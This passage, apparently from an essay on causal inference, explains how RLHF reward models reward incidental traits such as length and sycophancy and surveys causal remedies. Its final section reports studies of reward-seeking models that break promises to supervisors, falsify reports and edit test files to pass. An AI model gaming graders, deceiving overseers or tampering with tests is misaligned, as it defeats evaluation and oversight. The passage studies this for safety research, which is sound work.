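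If the hiring model were right, about 140 students in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between the two disclosed rules at the 5 percent significance level. Real differences may be much smaller. The researchers would need about 28,000 students per group to distinguish accuracies of 77 and 76 percent. They would need even more if they assigned whole classes to a rule, which may be necessary to stop students from telling each other how the secret rules work.

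Exam results would also show which rule made students better programmers, and a record of their hours would show how much time it took. The researchers could assign another group a rule that keeps public code but gives it less weight, which is the main alternative to dropping it. They should also repeat the course with rules refitted to the first year's exam results. Otherwise, the restricted rule might do better only because the other one was out of date.

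## When the respondent is an AI model in training

The programming course would take two years and require hundreds of students. AI developers routinely train models that respond to a predictor, and researchers have used this setting to test several causal remedies.

A language model is a program that writes an answer to a prompt. Developers often train one to give answers that people prefer, using a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback:

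1. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one.
2. The developer fits a reward model to these choices. A reward model is a predictor that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, called the reward. The difference between two rewards predicts how often raters choose one answer over the other. A lead of 1 point, for example, means 73 percent of the time.
3. A training algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher rewards, with a penalty for moving far from the original model.

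In the third step, the language model responds to the reward model much as an applicant responds to a scoring rule. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the quantity that training maximises as

average reward − (1/β) × distance from the original model

This is a benefit minus a penalty for changing, like an applicant's best response. The distance is large if the trained model often gives answers that the original would rarely have given. A higher β lowers the penalty for a given distance. The developer chooses β, whereas an employer has to estimate how difficult changes are for her applicants. At the optimum, each answer's probability is proportional to its original probability times e^(β × reward).

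### Traits that raters reward

Suppose the developer wants to know an answer's quality, such as whether it is accurate and relevant. Answers also have incidental traits, such as length, formatting or agreement with the user. The causal graph can then contain three connections:

- quality → recorded preference, because raters tend to choose better answers;
- trait ↔ quality, because a hidden common cause, such as a careful writer, can make answers both longer and better;
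- trait → recorded preference, because raters may like a trait for its own sake.

With only the first two, length is like public code in the hiring model. It helps predict which existing answers raters chose, but training can add length without adding quality.

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) includes the third arrow in its graph, which makes the trait a cause of the recorded preference, though still not of quality. A reward model restricted to the causes of preference would keep such a trait, and it could still predict raters' choices correctly while training filled the answers with flattery. The developer therefore has to decide which traits count as quality, and more preference data won't settle that.

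Experiments can at least show which traits people like. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to make them, for instance, longer, vaguer or more full of jargon, while changing as little else as possible. The comparison answer was also a rewrite, so that both versions showed the effects of rewriting. People and reward models then chose between the two.

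Reward models favoured lists about as often as people did, so the preference for lists is partly a real human one. On jargon and vagueness, reward models disagreed with the majority of raters more than half the time. Raters in the training data had favoured jargon only slightly, choosing the answer that used it 54 percent of the time when the other answer did not.

Training can amplify a trait such as agreeing with users' false beliefs, a form of sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues prove that a trait becomes more common exactly when it covaries positively with e^(β × reward) among the original model's answers. Suppose the original model agrees with a false belief in 30 percent of its answers, and agreeing adds 1 point to the reward. Training raises the share to 54 percent at β = 1 and 76 percent at β = 2.

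Shapira and colleagues compared the rewards for 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many prompts containing a false suggestion. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. The researchers then sampled several answers from a language model and kept the one with the highest reward. Sampling more answers led to more agreement on the prompts where agreeing answers had the higher average reward, and to less agreement on the others.

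Raters may choose an answer that agrees with a false belief because it feels supportive, or because they share the belief. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the effect of shared belief is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. That person's belief is then a hidden confounder, since it influences both the prompt and the choice. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) identify confounding by user-specific factors as a persistent problem in reward modelling. They recommend targeted interventions because observed choices have inherent limits.

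### Penalties and rewritten answers

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to make rewards independent of a trait that the developer names in advance:

1. Sort the answers into groups by the trait, such as ranges of length.
2. Fit the reward model to raters' choices, but add a penalty for any difference between the groups' distributions of rewards.
3. In a second version, called conditional, compare chosen answers only with other chosen answers, and rejected ones only with other rejected ones.
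4. Train the language model against the resulting reward model.

One test used preference pairs in which "Yes, you are right." was added to the chosen answer 80 percent of the time and to the rejected answer otherwise. A language model trained with an ordinary reward model then included the phrase in all 50 sampled answers for 93 percent of test prompts. The basic penalty reduced this to 63 percent and the conditional one to 20 percent.

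The planted correlation probably explains part of the difference between the two versions. Most answers with the phrase were good, so even a perfect judge of quality would give them higher rewards on average, and the basic penalty discourages this difference in rewards. But the conditional version isn't always better. On film reviews with a planted link between topic and sentiment, it led to accuracies of 55 to 69 percent, compared with 70 to 78 percent for an ordinary reward model and 85 to 90 percent for the basic penalty.

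A developer can't name every trait that training might exploit. The method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, by Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), requires a list of what makes answers good instead:

1. Ask a large language model which attributes determine quality, such as accuracy.
2. Have it rewrite an answer so that one attribute gets better or worse, and label the better version as preferred.
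3. Attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question and label them as ties.
4. Keep the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and train on them together with the original data.

The third step deals with traits that change along with quality. A rewrite that makes an answer about volcanoes more accurate may also make it longer. Both versions are useless as replies to a question about tax law, so a reward model that still scores the longer one higher for that question must be using an incidental trait, such as length.

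On RewardBench, a standard test of choosing the better of two answers, this method was right 87.8 percent of the time with one base model, compared with 81.2 percent for an ordinary reward model and 82.5 percent for an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs. The gains were largest on safety and reasoning. On difficult chat questions, it did worse than the earlier method in three of six comparisons.

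Srivastava and colleagues also used reward models to pick the best of several answers, and GPT-4 judged the picks. With 4 answers, GPT-4 preferred their model's pick in 28 percent of cases and the ordinary model's in 14 percent. With 32 answers, the figures were 45 and 22 percent. Both rose because ties became rarer, and the ratio stayed at about two to one.

The causal knowledge in this method comes from the language model that lists the attributes and rewrites the answers. If that model treats a confident tone as a sign of accuracy, the new pairs will train the reward model to do the same.

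Corrections can also go too far. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which an answer with an exaggerated trait always loses. Average disagreement with human raters fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, but disagreement rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent for lists and from 40.6 to 44.4 percent for sycophancy. Before the correction, the reward models hadn't favoured either of these traits more than people did.

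### Cheap interventions and wide searches

An employer who wants to know whether publishing code builds skill has to get applicants to publish more of it. An AI developer can rewrite an answer herself and ask people to rate both versions. She can also train a language model against a candidate reward model and inspect the result before releasing anything, while an employer can't test how applicants will respond to a hiring rule before using it.

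In other ways the developer's problem is harder. The language model writes the whole answer, so it can alter every feature the reward model extracts from it. The stable blanket then contains only the causes of quality, such as accuracy, and the reward model has to infer these from that same text.

Training also searches far more widely than an applicant would, who might try a few ways to improve her record. It can sample a huge number of answers and make those that score well more likely, including answers unlike any that raters have seen.

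Rare errors in the reward matter a great deal when training is strong. Suppose every answer that corrects a false belief gets a reward of 1. Answers that agree with the belief get 0, except for one in twenty, which get 5 because of some odd feature. Agreement earns less on average, and mild training (β = 0.1) slightly reduces the share of answers that agree, from 30 to 29 percent. But that share rises to 57 percent at β = 1 and 98 percent at β = 2. A developer who tested only mild training would conclude that the reward model discourages agreement.

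Ordinary accuracy tests can miss this danger. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained the same language model on mathematics against four reward models. The table gives averages over two sets of problems, in percent.

| Reward model | Correct choices on test pairs | Language model's accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
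| None (before this training) | – | 66.9 |
| Ordinary | 67.9 | 67.8 |
| Information bottleneck | 66.1 | 48.0 |
| Goal-conditioned | 68.3 | 72.5 |
| Causal factors | 70.1 | 74.0 |

The ordinary and bottleneck reward models differ by less than 2 points on test pairs, but the language models trained against them differ by about 20 points. During training against the bottleneck model, predicted rewards and actual accuracy diverged sharply.

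The last row is Yang and colleagues' own method. It splits the reward model's internal representation of an answer into two parts, computes the reward from only one of them, and trains the other to contain nothing that helps predict raters' choices. They call the part used for the reward causal, but the method uses no interventions and no comparison between environments. If an answer's length predicts raters' choices, nothing clearly keeps length out of the "causal" part.

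Despite this objection, when the researchers planted a phrase mostly in chosen answers, their reward model lost only 1.7 points of accuracy on altered test data, while the ordinary one lost 11.4. Limiting how much information the first part of the model can hold may filter out some incidental traits, but it doesn't identify causes in general.

### When the grader becomes the target

In the examples so far, training strengthened traits that happened to score well. A language model could also learn to represent the process that scores it (the grader) and to produce whatever the grader seems to reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

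When the grader rewards what the developer intends, a reward-seeking model and one that follows the developer's intentions behave identically, so observation alone can't distinguish them. The employer had the same difficulty with two hiring models that fitted the same records. Højmark and colleagues also solve the problem by intervening, but they change what the model treats as true about the grader.

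They train two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards one coding style and users prefer the opposite style. In the second copy's documents, these preferences are swapped. The measure is

how often the first copy uses the style − how often the second copy does

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over the users', and a negative gap means the reverse. The documents include the users' preference because a model that learned only about the grader's might infer that users want the same thing.

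The researchers applied this to four stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3 model, without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late stages, whether the opposing preference came from users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. Gaps between pairs that didn't include the grader changed much less, which is evidence against the explanation that the model had simply learned the documents better by the later stages.

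Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other set it was the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
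|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

Two models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, provide further evidence. Both had learned to edit the test files when trained on programming tasks with automatic tests, even though such tests might seem as secure as a supervised exam. On one coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points for one model, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. For the other, it was 15 points, compared with 2.

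The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run and mostly from short tasks. On two of the four main coding tests, the increase was small and uncertain. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in ways that Højmark and colleagues didn't check.

If reward-seeking grows in this way, removing incidental traits from the reward model solves only part of the problem. A reward-seeking model would then give good answers wherever it detected a grader, but might behave differently elsewhere. Similarly, an applicant who practises only because the employer's filter rewards practice may stop once she has the job, even if the filter measured her skill correctly when she applied.
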